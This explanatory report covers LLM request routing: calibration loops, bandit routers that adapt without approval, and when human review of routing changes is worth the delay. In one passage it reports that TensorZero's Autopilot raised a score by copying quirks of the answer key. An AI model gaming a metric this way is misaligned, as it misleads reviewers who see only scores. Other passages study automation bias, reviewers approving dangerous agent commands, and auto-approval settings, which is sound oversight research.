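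A cent per decision is very little for a coding session that lasts several minutes. The design would suit the online shop's order-status questions poorly, because 600,000 decisions a month would cost $6,000 and use up most of the $9,600 saving.

A calibration job acts as the tuning agent. On a fixed schedule, it compares the router's choices and reasons with the cost and duration of each run. It looks for routine work that went to a more capable model than it needed and hard work that may have gone to one that wasn't capable enough. It then proposes edits to the prompt, sometimes to a single sentence. Engineers review the proposals and test prompt edits by replaying past requests before release.

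Such a replay shows which requests the new wording would send to a different model. It shows how well that model would do the work only if Abnormal also reruns the coding, and the company doesn't say whether it does. Prose is easy to review, but a changed sentence in a prompt might affect any request, whereas a program can confine an edit to one line of a routing file.

Abnormal also plans to test a replacement for the routing model, TypeSafe's Jev, and that change would need a replay too.

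### How much did routing save?

Abnormal compared an earlier sample of runs, when Nora used a frontier model by default, with a recent sample under routing. The average model cost per attempt (one run of a coding request) fell 68%, and the median fell 87%. The median time inside the agent fell from 36.4 to 11.3 minutes. Because the median cost fell further than the average, a few expensive runs probably account for a larger share of the bill than before, and further savings would have to come largely from them.

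Abnormal made this comparison itself, and the mix of work may have changed between the samples. Suppose small jobs cost $1 and large ones $10, whatever the routing policy. If small jobs grew from 40% to 80% of requests, the average cost would fall 56% and the median 90% without any better routing. Nothing in Abnormal's account suggests a shift that large, and replacing a frontier default with cheaper models should save a lot, but the exact percentages deserve little weight. Price cuts over the summer may also have lowered costs. However, the recent sample includes trials of new models and runs where engineers chose the model, and Abnormal says both raise that sample's average.

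The cost figures are also per attempt rather than per completed task, so they don't show whether cheaper models needed more retries. For the same work, attempts per completed task would have to more than triple to cancel a 68% saving, so the model bill very likely fell. But Abnormal reports no success rate, and an hour of an engineer's time spent repairing bad code could cost more than the model did.

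Even if the whole 68% is real, it measures the switch from one default model to routing. Nearly all of it could have come from the first version of the prompt, before the calibration job proposed any changes. To measure the effect of an approved edit, Abnormal could keep using the previous prompt for a random share of requests for a few weeks and compare the two groups. It already picks requests at random when it tries out new models, so this would be a fairly small addition.

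### The Astra trial

Abnormal used its loop to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company first sent Astra a random 10% of eligible requests across all of Nora's work. It saw no return on simpler jobs, so it narrowed the trial to requests that the router had assigned to GPT-5.6 Sol. These were harder, and Astra's extra capability seemed most likely to justify its price there. Abnormal eventually gave Astra 40% of them.

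Astra looked much faster per request, but its jobs were also smaller. Random assignment should even out job sizes in a large sample, so either the sample was small or something besides chance affected which jobs Astra received. To correct for the difference, Abnormal compared the models per turn, or step in the agent's work. Astra took 14% less time per turn but cost about twice as much as Sol. It cost more than Sol at every reasoning-effort setting the company tested.

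If both models need the same number of turns, an 11-minute session that costs $2 with Sol would cost $4 with Astra and finish about a minute and a half sooner. The extra $2 works out to roughly $76 per hour saved, which might be worth paying if an engineer is waiting for the result but is poor value if the engineer has moved on to other work.

However, a more capable model may finish a job in fewer turns, and the per-turn comparison hides that advantage. At twice the cost per turn, Astra would match Sol's total cost if it needed half as many turns. Comparing requests that looked equally large before the run would have been a fairer correction.

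Abnormal ended the trial because it found no demonstrated gain in capability to justify Astra's higher price. That doesn't prove that Astra is no better at this work. Engineers can still ask for Astra by name. It is unclear from the account whether the calibration job or a person first suggested stopping.

### RouteNLP's pilot did not test its loop

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *RouteNLP*, describe a more automated loop that improves the models as well as the routing. A router sends each request to one of four models, the strongest of which is GPT-4-Turbo, and passes it up a tier if the answer looks uncertain. The loop then works in four steps:

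1. It collects the requests that moved up a tier and groups similar ones.
2. It ranks the groups by their size and by how far the cheaper model fell short.
3. The strongest model writes example answers for the worst groups, and the cheaper models train on them.
4. The loop retrains the router and recalculates its thresholds.

On benchmark tasks, three rounds cut the cost from 20.3% to 15.9% of what GPT-4-Turbo alone would have cost, while quality rose slightly. Training on the same amount of randomly chosen data cut it only to 18.4%, which is decent evidence that studying the failures helps. The paper describes no approval step between retraining and use.

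The April 2026 paper also reports an eight-week pilot in a company's customer-service division, with about 5,000 requests a day. Costs were 58% lower than if GPT-4-Turbo had answered everything. Two senior service agents graded 500 randomly chosen answers:

| | Previous system | RouteNLP |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 93.8% | 91.0% |
| Marginal answers | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Unacceptable answers | 1.8% | 2.6% |
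| Escalations to people | 3.1% | 4.2% |

The company accepted the rise in unacceptable answers in return for the saving. But the 2.6% rate comes from only 13 of 500 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 4.4%. The audit was too small to show whether the rate had stayed the same or doubled. Complaints did not change significantly, though that is weak evidence of quality.

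The rise in escalations may matter more than either. If the rates apply to all 5,000 daily requests, staff handled 55 more escalations a day. The paper lists GPT-4-Turbo at $8 per thousand. If that means per thousand requests, as it appears to, sending every request to GPT-4-Turbo would cost $40 a day, and the 58% saving would be about $23. That saving would disappear if each extra escalation cost more than 42 cents, and the online shop pays $4 for one. Guo and colleagues don't make this calculation. The pilot was not a randomised trial, so routing may not have caused the whole increase.

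Guo and colleagues list as a limitation that the improvement loop ran on benchmark data, not on failures from production. The pilot therefore tested a router that the loop had produced, with weekly recalibration of its thresholds. It didn't test whether the loop can learn from live traffic, although the introduction calls this the first such loop "validated in a multi-week production deployment". Live requests also failed in two ways that the benchmark had missed, so the loop had no chance to correct them. Some requests contained garbled text from scanned documents, and others referred back to earlier messages.

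### Proposals that people checked by hand

In *SEAR*, Zhang, Zheng and Xu (2026) used logs to propose a model change, which a person then checked. Their system samples requests from a company's traffic, and an LLM judge fills in about 100 database fields for each, such as the task type and the cause of any problem. A database query can then rank models for a class of requests.

For one organisation's simple requests, the query ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite first, with a quality score of 17.57 out of 18, compared with 17.00 for the incumbent, Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini's price was 90% lower for input tokens and 92% lower for output tokens, but the paper doesn't compare measured cost per session.

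The researchers replayed 100 sessions through Gemini and compared the answers themselves. They judged 72 pairs to be ties, preferred Gemini in 12 and preferred Claude in 16. People therefore placed the cheaper model slightly behind, whereas the LLM judge had placed it ahead. Zhang and colleagues call the quality "effectively tied", but with only 100 sessions, the 95% range for switching to Gemini runs from a net gain of 6 points to a net loss of 14. The ranking needed as few as ten sessions per model, so the human check was worthwhile, though a larger one would have been better.

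Zhang and colleagues say many teams prefer to review and validate such changes offline before deployment. They don't report that the organisation made the switch.

A team at PayPal has designed a review process for much larger sums. *Task-to-Model Optimization for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants* (Manoharan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a business that spends millions of dollars a month on a coding assistant, about 98% of it on two models. The process groups coding sessions by type and difficulty, tests cheaper models inside the tools developers use, and ranks possible replacements by how much each would save. Leadership reviews the programme every month. After a model release or a price change, the team must rerun the tests before any routing change ships.

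A replacement qualifies only if its pass rate *P* is high enough to pay for its failures:

$$P > 1 - \frac{C_{\text{old}} - C_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{old}} + W}$$

Here *C* is the cost of an attempt with the old or new model, and *W* is the cost of the developer's wait when the new model fails and the old one takes over. Suppose the new model costs $1 a task and the old one $4. The new model must pass more than half of its tasks if each failure wastes $2 of the developer's time, and more than three quarters if each failure wastes $8. Like the formula in *Cost-of-Pass*, this one works only if someone notices each failure.

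The team measured how often one cheaper model, GLM-5.2, completed tasks of two types:

| Type of work | Easy | Medium | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing code versions with Git | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Building user interfaces | 100% | 50% | 25% |

The proposal moves Git work of up to medium difficulty to GLM-5.2, but only easy interface work. A single rule for all coding would have been wrong for some of that work. The perfect scores warrant some caution because the team's minimum is 30 tasks per group, and a model that passes all 30 could still fail nearly one task in ten.

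Manoharan and colleagues estimate that these moves would save about 2.5% of monthly spending on the assistant. They call the figure illustrative, because they assumed how the work divides by difficulty, and they have no results from a live comparison.

### What vendors sell

Several companies sell tools that could supply parts of such a loop, including Amazon's cloud business, AWS, through its AgentCore service. According to AWS's *How it works*, the service reads records of an agent's work and returns a revised prompt or tool description with reasons for the change. Customers can store the revision in a versioned bundle of settings, which can also name the model. AWS's *Recommendations* tells them to review and test suggestions before applying them. Since June 2026, customers have also been able to compare versions on live traffic before a full release, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock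 AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities to continuously improve agents* (2026). The automatic suggestions cover prompts and tool descriptions, so customers have to propose a change of model separately.

LangWatch, which sells software for testing and monitoring AI agents, has an agent called Langy that proposes prompt and code changes as pull requests but never merges them. Its competitor Langfuse (2026) describes something closer to model routing. It says existing tools can automate testing a newly released model and opening a pull request with the adapted agent. Neither company gives a measured saving from routing in its description of the approval step.

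TensorZero's Autopilot went further, since it could recommend models, rewrite prompts and set up live comparisons. *We're building an automated AI engineer, and it works*, by Mehta and Bianconi, reports tests on eight tasks. Each test started with GPT-5 mini and offered six models of similar cost to choose from. Success at airline customer service rose from 34% to 51%, and swapping models helped more there than rewriting the prompt. Retail customer service only went from 38.8% to 40.1%, well within the margin of error, although Mehta and Bianconi say performance improved dramatically on every task.

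The largest gain, from 11% to 78%, came on a task of picking out names in text. Autopilot found odd labelling patterns in the answer key and wrote prompts that copied them. A reviewer who saw only the score would probably approve such a change, even though users might prefer the cleaner labels that the scoring penalised.

Autopilot's users could also reduce the number of approvals. TensorZero (2026) announced a "YOLO Mode" in its release notes on 5 February, a name that other coding tools use for running without confirmation. On 16 February, it allowed Autopilot to edit users' local configuration files, and on 26 February it let users choose which of Autopilot's actions to approve automatically. A company could therefore start with an approval step and gradually switch most of it off.

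TensorZero listed Autopilot as a private beta. In June 2026, Bianconi, the chief executive, announced that the company was winding the project down, so published results from customers now look unlikely. He was replying to a Hacker News post by hek2sch (2026), *AI OSS tool repo goes archived over night after raising $7.3M Seed*.

### The cases compared

The organisations in the table all measured their own systems, and none has published results from before and after a single approved routing change.

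| Case | What the system proposes | Who approves | Measured results | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Edits to the routing prompt, and changes to model trials | Engineers, after review and replay | Cost per attempt down 68% after routing began | The company |
| Guo and colleagues | Retrained models and router | No approval step described | Cost down 58% in a pilot, with more escalations | The researchers, with two service agents grading answers |
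| Zhang and colleagues | A cheaper model for simple requests | Researchers checked it, with no release reported | 12 wins, 16 losses and 72 ties in a replay | The researchers |
| Manoharan and colleagues | A ranked list of model replacements | Monthly leadership review | Pass rates in tests, but no live savings | The PayPal team |
| Mehta and Bianconi | Models, prompts and live comparisons | The user, who can automate approvals | Benchmark scores | The vendor |

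## How do routers that adapt without approval work?

A router that waits for approval can keep sending questions to a model that has gotten worse. Suppose a provider quietly updates model B on a Friday evening, and its accuracy on order-status questions drops from 93% to 80%. If nobody at the shop notices until Monday evening, model B answers 60,000 questions by then and gets 7,800 more of them wrong than it would have before the update. A router that learns from each graded answer could start moving questions to model A on Friday evening, as long as the grades arrive in time.

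*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, April 2026) makes probably the strongest case so far for routers that adapt without approval. It describes an open-source router that responds to changes in price and quality by itself. The operator limits average spending per request, and nobody approves the router's choices within that limit.

### Learning from one answer at a time

The router is a contextual bandit, a method named after slot machines, which are also called one-armed bandits. A gambler who doesn't know which of several machines pays best has to try them all, but every pull on a bad machine wastes money. In the contextual version, the gambler sees a clue before each pull, and the best machine depends on the clue. For a router, the clue is the request, the machines are the models, and the payout is the grade of the answer. The router receives a grade only for the model it chose, so its records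 have the same gap as the shop's.

A common solution is to add an uncertainty bonus to each model's estimated grade. Suppose the router estimates that model A is 94% accurate on some kind of question, give or take one point, and that model B is 92% accurate, give or take four. With the bonus, A scores 95 and B scores 96, so the router tries B. Each graded answer then shrinks B's bonus, and B keeps the traffic only if its answers are good.

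### Choosing, pacing and forgetting

ParetoBandit first turns each request into a list *x* of 26 numbers that represent its meaning. It then picks the model *a* with the highest score:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left[\hat\theta_a^{\top}x_t + \alpha\sqrt{x_t^{\top}A_a^{-1}x_t} - (\lambda_c+\lambda_t)\,\tilde c_a\right]$$

The first term is the predicted grade, a weighted sum of the 26 numbers with weights θ learned separately for each model. The second is the uncertainty bonus, which is large for a request unlike any on which that model has been graded. The matrix *A* summarises those graded requests. The third term is a cost penalty, where *c̃* is the model's price on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. The multiplier on *c̃* has a fixed part, 0.3 by default, and a part λₜ that changes with spending.

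The tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Large and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which had average grades of 0.793, 0.923 and 0.932 and scaled prices of 0, 0.333 and 0.583. Without the bonus, their scores at a multiplier of 0.3 are 0.79, 0.82 and 0.76, so an average request goes to Mistral. At a multiplier of 0.5, Mistral's score falls to 0.76 while Llama's stays at 0.79, so the request goes to Llama.

A budget controller moves the multiplier. After each request, it updates a running average of cost and compares it with the ceiling *B*:

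$$\bar c_t = 0.95\,\bar c_{t-1} + 0.05\,c_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \left[\lambda_t + 0.05\left(\frac{\bar c_t}{B}-1\right)\right]_0^{5}$$

The brackets keep λ between 0 and 5. If average spending stays at twice the ceiling, λ rises by 0.05 with each request, and four requests are enough to switch the average request from Mistral to Llama. When spending drops below the ceiling, λ falls.

The router also applies a hard price limit whenever λ is above zero. It excludes any model priced above the most expensive model's price divided by 1 + λ, which always rules out the most expensive model. In the tests, a typical Gemini answer cost $0.015. One such answer pushes the running average cost over a ceiling of $0.00066, and Gemini then stays unavailable until λ returns to zero.

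The third part is gradual forgetting. Before the router adds a new grade *r* for a model, it shrinks that model's old records:

$$A_a \leftarrow \gamma^{d}A_a + x_t x_t^{\top}, \qquad b_a \leftarrow \gamma^{d}b_a + r_t x_t, \qquad \hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1}b_a$$

Here *d* is the number of requests since the model's last update, and γ is 0.997. A grade loses half its weight after about 231 requests and 95% after 1,000. Without forgetting, months of good grades would outweigh a sudden run of bad ones. The router also raises the bonus of models it hasn't used recently, so it eventually retries them.

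Taberner-Miller found that tuning only for stable conditions selects a setting under which the router never discounts old data, because that data stays useful when nothing changes. She therefore also tested each setting on a simulated model failure and chose one that did well in both conditions.

The router chooses randomly only to break ties, so the shop couldn't use its logs for inverse-propensity estimates. The shop would still need replays or random exploration to evaluate a different policy.

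### Four simulated tests

All three models answered 1,824 prompts from public benchmarks in advance, and another model, DeepSeek-R1, graded every answer from 0 to 1. The router started with knowledge from 8,374 separate prompts. The simulation then gave it the 1,824 graded prompts and, for each one, revealed only the grade of the model the router chose. Taberner-Miller repeated each test 20 times with different random seeds.

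The first test kept prices and quality constant. At a ceiling of $0.00023 per request, the router sent 56% of prompts to Llama and 44% to Mistral, and got 92% of Gemini's average grade for 2% of its cost. Most of that comes from the mix of models, since sending a random 44% of prompts to Mistral would have got about 91%. Across all budgets, the router's result was about 0.35% below the envelope of the three fixed models, so under stable conditions a good routing file would do about as well.

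The second test cut Gemini's price to almost nothing for 608 prompts and then restored it. The figures below are average spending as a multiple of the ceiling, for the tightest of three budgets:

| Router | Normal prices | Gemini almost free | Prices restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bandit | 1.07 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Plain bandit, told of price changes | 1.07 | 0.99 | 1.44 |
| Bandit with forgetting, no controller | 2.62 | 0.88 | 5.50 |
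| ParetoBandit | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.04 |

ParetoBandit used more of Gemini while it was cheap, which raised the average grade by 0.071, and cut back when the price returned. The plain bandit looks good here but spent more than three times the ceiling with the loosest budget, both before and after the price cut. ParetoBandit never exceeded a ceiling by more than about 4% in any test. (The paper's abstract says 0.4%, which doesn't fit these results.)

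In the third test, Mistral's grade dropped to 0.75 while its price stayed the same. A baseline without budget control detected the drop but spent up to 6.9 times the ceiling. This baseline had only a fixed cost penalty and no ceiling, so the comparison shows that staying within a budget requires a controller, but not that this controller is better than others.

ParetoBandit kept to its budget but only partly responded to the drop. With the middle budget, it cut Mistral's share of the traffic from 71% to 50%. By then, Llama had the higher average grade and cost about an eighteenth as much, so Mistral was probably still getting far too much of the traffic. After Mistral recovered, the average grade returned to 97.5% of its original level within 608 prompts. Recovery took longer after larger drops.

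The last test added a fourth model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, about which the router had no prior information. The router had to send the new model 20 prompts before it could choose freely. When the new model was good and cheap, the router adopted it in all 80 trials within about 142 prompts. It rejected a bad new model every time and, under tight budgets, rarely used a good but expensive one. On live traffic, those first 20 prompts would be customers' questions on any topic.

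### Live grades are scarcer and noisier

The rewards in these tests were fixed scores from an LLM judge, which Taberner-Miller lists as a limitation because human feedback is noisier and often missing. The tests also used only stored answers, and the scores arrived without delay.

Noise alone would be a serious problem at the shop. If the shop graded every order-status answer as right or wrong, then with γ at 0.997, even a simple running average of a model's accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, because answers more than an hour or so old would barely count. The router couldn't reliably distinguish model A's 94% from model B's 93%, but it could detect a fall to 80%, the kind of change it was built for.

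Missing grades make this worse because the forgetting rule counts all requests, including those without a grade. If the shop graded 1% of answers, earlier grades would lose about a quarter of their weight between one grade and the next, leaving the router with a memory of roughly four graded answers. Raising γ to 0.99997 would restore a memory of about 333 graded answers, but those would span 33,000 requests, or more than a day and a half of traffic. The paper lists this retuning as future work.

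Much of what a router learns about individual prompts may also be specific to the judge that grades the answers. When two other judges graded answers to 2,000 of the prompts, both ranked the three models in the same order as DeepSeek-R1, but each agreed with it on the best model for only about half of the prompts. By their grades, a router that always picked the model DeepSeek-R1 graded highest would average 0.955 and 0.923, slightly worse than the 0.964 and 0.928 for always using Gemini.

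### Setting a quality target instead

ParetoBandit gets the best quality it can for a given budget, whereas the shop wants the lowest bill that meets an accuracy floor. *PROTEUS*, from January 2026, describes a router for the shop's version of the problem. The operator attaches an accuracy target τ to each request, so premium customers might get 95% and others 85%. The training rule for λ, the price on wrong answers, compares accuracy *p̄* on each batch of requests with the target:

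$$\lambda \leftarrow \left[\lambda + 0.4\,(\tau - \bar p)\right]_+$$

In this way, the router learns which targets require expensive models. On two benchmarks, it met every fixed target tested. When the targets changed during a session, it met them 77% of the time on one benchmark and 82–86% on the other. It averaged 90.1% accuracy on the first benchmark, where no other learned router in the comparison exceeded 77.2%, a lead large enough to warrant an independent check.

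The router responds to new targets at once, but it doesn't learn after deployment. Training fixes λ and the models' prices, so a large price change requires retraining, which takes about four hours on one graphics processor. Training also needs answers marked right or wrong for every model. If a provider quietly made a model worse, the router would keep choosing that model as before until someone retrained the router.

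### Learning only among approved models

Under the roadmap for Router Learning, a feature of the vLLM Semantic Router project, online learning may change which model answers a request, but only among candidates that have already passed validation and only within set protections. Changes to signals, request categories and policy remain offline, where people can review and reverse them.

If the shop adopted this design, a reviewer could approve models A and B as candidates for order-status questions. The router would then learn how to divide the questions between them. It couldn't send them to any other model, lower the confidence threshold or create a new class.

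vLLM's *Harden the Router Learning runtime contract* (2026) gives the order of the checks for each request. The session rules in version 0.3 suggest what the first and last of them look for:

1. **Protection preflight.** The router checks whether it is free to change models at all, which it isn't while a tool's reply is pending.
2. **Adaptation strategy.** If a change is possible, the learning method proposes one of the candidates, based on past outcomes. The default method is called `routing_sampling`.
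3. **Protection switch.** The router decides whether to accept the proposed change. In vLLM's session rules, this means weighing the expected gain in quality against the cost of a handover.

The learning step therefore sits between two checks that it can't overrule. Operators can also configure learning separately for each routing rule. The ticket mentions modes for bypassing, observing and applying it. The shop might bypass learning for refunds and only observe it for order status. Judging by its name, observing would record which model the router would have chosen, but not how well that model would have answered.

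Approving a list of candidates means accepting any split between them, so the reviewer has to be comfortable with both the worst and the most expensive model on the list. If A and B are both on it, the router might send every question to B, which would produce 6,000 more wrong answers a month. Adding model C would let the monthly cost of the class rise from $12,000 to $36,000, unless the protections also limited spending.

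Learning also means that the routing file alone doesn't determine which model answers a customer's question. The choice also depends on what the router has learned so far, and restoring an old file wouldn't by itself restore what the router had learned when that file was in use. To address this, the roadmap proposes keeping records complete enough to reconstruct each choice and its results.

By mid-July 2026, the project's code included the basic learning path and the interface for reporting outcomes. Developers still had to verify that future learning methods couldn't bypass the checks, and to define what happens when the learned data is missing. vLLM's *Define distributed Router Learning state semantics* (2026) adds that running copies of the router don't share what they learn. If the shop ran four copies, each would learn from about a quarter of the questions, and the same question might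 go to different models depending on which copy received it. The tickets include no measurements of whether the learning improves answers.

### What the reward leaves out

A router that learns online can correct only the errors that lower its reward. In ParetoBandit's third test, the simulation lowered Mistral's grades directly, so the router was bound to detect the drop in quality. The drop was "silent" only in that Mistral's price and availability didn't change. If model B began giving wrong delivery dates in more confident language, an LLM judge might give it higher grades, and the router would send it more questions. More data wouldn't help, because every new grade would contain the same mistake.

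Rare requests are a different problem. Suppose one order-status question in 1,000 is about a parcel held at customs. By the time the next one arrives, the grade from the last has lost 95% of its weight, so the router has to rely on what it learned from similar questions, which may be much easier. Forgetting more slowly would help with these questions but delay the router's response to a failing model. The shop could give customs questions their own class and memory, but in vLLM's design that rule change would go through review.

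In longer conversations, even a perfectly accurate grade may come too late to show which choice of model went wrong, because only the end result is graded. *Response-Informed Value Estimation for Cost-Aware Multi-Turn LLM Routing* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that learns from recorded conversations to estimate how each choice affects the final result. On a benchmark of multi-step reasoning tasks, it solved more tasks than the strongest earlier multi-turn router and spent 74.7% less on model calls. This method helps when the harm is visible by the end of the task.

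Some harm appears only weeks later. Suppose model B tells customers they have 60 days to return goods, when the shop allows 30. The customers are pleased, and a judge that hasn't seen the returns policy passes the answers. The shop finds out when it has to refuse late returns or pay for them. By then, the router may have handled another 100,000 refund requests and recorded each wrong promise as a success.

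Late grades can also mislead. ParetoBandit stores the 26 numbers for each request so it can use a grade that arrives hours later, but its update rule gives that grade full weight, as if the model had just answered. If a complaint arrives three weeks late and the provider has since fixed model B, the router lowers the repaired model's score for the old version's mistake.

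## When is human approval worth the delay?

A person reviewing model B's answers might have noticed the promise of 60-day returns or clicked "approve" without reading that far. An approval step's value depends on how often reviewers catch such mistakes and how much the shop loses by delaying good changes.

### How much do reviewers catch?

People tend to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. The strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

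*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions reports. The researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as an emission. Offering a small bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

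In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of actions that went beyond the assigned task. The rate varied widely by action, with 88% letting the assistant phone the airport unasked but only 21% letting it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

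*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the lowest catch rate. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt in each coding session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures while arguing for that check. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects.

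People can also be too suspicious of AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with the American public and West Point cadets, both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions where a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's suggestions raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right, but did not significantly raise it where the model was wrong.

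### What happened when the volume doubled?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, pull requests per developer had reached 2.09 times their early-2025 level. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

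| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

He et al. call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share that undid earlier pull requests stayed flat.

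The lost human comments may have caught many problems. The AI reviewers may have caught the same ones, or the extra defects may be of a kind that nobody fixes by undoing a whole change. He and colleagues warn that merge and revert rates miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also describe the company as an unusually favourable case. A company that halved its review effort and saw no increase in rollbacks would therefore still not know what share of defects its reviewers catch.

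Individual reviewers also seem to become less strict with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents may have improved, and the study didn't directly measure the quality of their code.

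Other studies of open-source projects differ on how closely people review pull requests made with AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI help had no outside review or comment. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones, though they also merged faster on average.

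### Which findings apply to routing changes?

None of these studies tested routing proposals. Fatigue is probably a smaller problem for routing proposals than for permission prompts, because there might be only a few a month and each comes with evidence. Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of its coding agent's plans. Some of those rejections may be matters of taste, so 39% isn't the rate at which users catch bad plans, but it suggests that people read plans more carefully than prompts. If the tuning agent filed ten proposals a day, the results on fatigue would be much more relevant.

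The gap between easy and hard errors in Beck's experiment probably also applies to reviewing routing changes. The gate's automatic checks reject misspelt fields and forbidden models, so most errors left for a person take understanding to spot, such as a test sample from an unusual week. People in the experiment caught 31% of the conceptual errors. A reviewer who knows the shop's business should do better than its paid participants, but assuming that reviewers catch half of all bad routing changes may still be optimistic.

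### A rule for deciding

Approval pays when the harm it prevents is worth more than the delay and the reviewer's time:

$$p \times c \times L \times T \;>\; (1-p)\times G \times d + R$$

On the left, *p* is the chance that a change is bad, *c* is the share of bad changes that reviewers catch, *L* is the daily loss from a bad change, and *T* is the number of days until monitoring would catch it. On the right, *G* is the daily gain from a good change, *d* is the number of days that approval delays it, and *R* is the cost of the review.

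Suppose a wrong order-status answer costs the shop $1, and switching from model A to model B saves $9,600 a month. If model B is one percentage point less accurate, the extra errors cost $6,000 a month and the shop gains $120 a day overall. If model B is five points less accurate, the extra errors cost $30,000 a month and the shop loses $680 a day.

Suppose also that one change in ten is bad, reviewers catch half of the bad changes, monitoring would take a week to notice one, and a review costs $100. The review is then worth 0.10 × 0.50 × $680 × 7 = $238. With a one-day delay, it costs 0.90 × $120 + $100 = $208, slightly less than it is worth. With a three-day delay, it costs $424, and the shop would do better to skip it. The break-even delay is about 31 hours.

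In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience. With a 13.5-hour wait, the shop's review would cost $161 and still be worth more than it cost. If a board met once a quarter, proposals would wait 45 days on average, and the shop would lose $4,860 in gains before the review began.

### What moves the answer most?

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the delay at one day unless it says otherwise.

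| Change to the example | Review is worth | Review costs | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $238 | $208 | Yes |
| 5% of changes are bad | $119 | $214 | No |
| 20% of changes are bad | $476 | $196 | Yes |
| Reviewers catch 31% | $148 | $208 | No |
| Monitoring takes 2 days | $68 | $208 | No |
| Monitoring takes 30 days | $1,020 | $208 | Yes |
| Bad changes are 2 points worse | $28 | $208 | No |
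| Delay is 3 days | $238 | $424 | No |
| An error costs $1.25 | $326 | $163 | Yes |

The four inputs on the left side of the rule multiply, so halving any of them halves the value of review. Detection time probably has the widest range. A canary with a stopping rule can cut it to a few days, while a fault that the shop's grades don't reveal may go undetected for months. A canary also reduces the daily loss. If only 5% of customers see model B, a bad change loses $34 a day, and reviewing a change first is worth about $12 even if monitoring takes a week to detect the problem.

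The catch rate and the detection time aren't independent. If an LLM judge passes too many of model B's wrong answers, monitoring based on that judge will miss the fault, and so will a reviewer who reads only the judge's scores. Review helps in such cases only if the person reads some answers or has information that the monitoring lacks, even though the monitoring failure makes review look very valuable.

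A higher cost per error reduces the gain from a good change and increases the loss from a bad one. At $1.25 per error, review is worth its cost even with a three-day delay. Review is harder to justify for small request classes because its cost stays roughly fixed. For a class with a thirtieth of the order-status traffic, the same review would be worth about $8 and cost $104.

When one person reviews everything, reviewing one proposal can delay others. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study when a system should send an uncertain answer to a human expert. Under their best policy, it does so only when the expected cost of an error exceeds the combined cost of the expert's time and the longer queue. They assume that experts are always right, which overstates the benefit of asking one. In the shop, if a minor threshold edit holds up the order-status proposal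 for a day, the delay costs an expected $108, which the rule leaves out when applied to the threshold edit alone.

### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers sometimes refuse good changes. In Yan's study, people who reviewed each action blocked about 6% of the actions that the task required. If the shop's reviewer refuses good changes at the same rate, and each refusal loses a month's gain of $3,600, the expected cost of a review rises by $194. The order-status review would then cost more than it saves, even with a delay of only one day.

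Rare, large harms, by contrast, make review more valuable. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 would lead to a $5 million loss, perhaps by leaking customers' data. If reviewers catch half of these proposals, preventing the losses adds $250 to the value of each review, more than the $238 from ordinary mistakes. But the shop could never estimate that chance from experience, because at 20 proposals a year it would expect one case every 500 years. An average also understates the harm if the loss would put the shop out of business.

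The rule has no term for accountability either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the principle of tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. An approval record names a person but doesn't prove that they understood the change. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call approval without comprehension meaningless. They propose that auditors question the responsible people about selected pieces of work, without AI help, and that work on a piece stops if nobody can explain it. The proposal is for laboratories that build frontier models. A full audit would be excessive for a parcel assistant, but a manager could ask the reviewer once a quarter to explain why an approved change was safe. Accountability may also raise the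 catch rate, since Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked more and relied less on automation.

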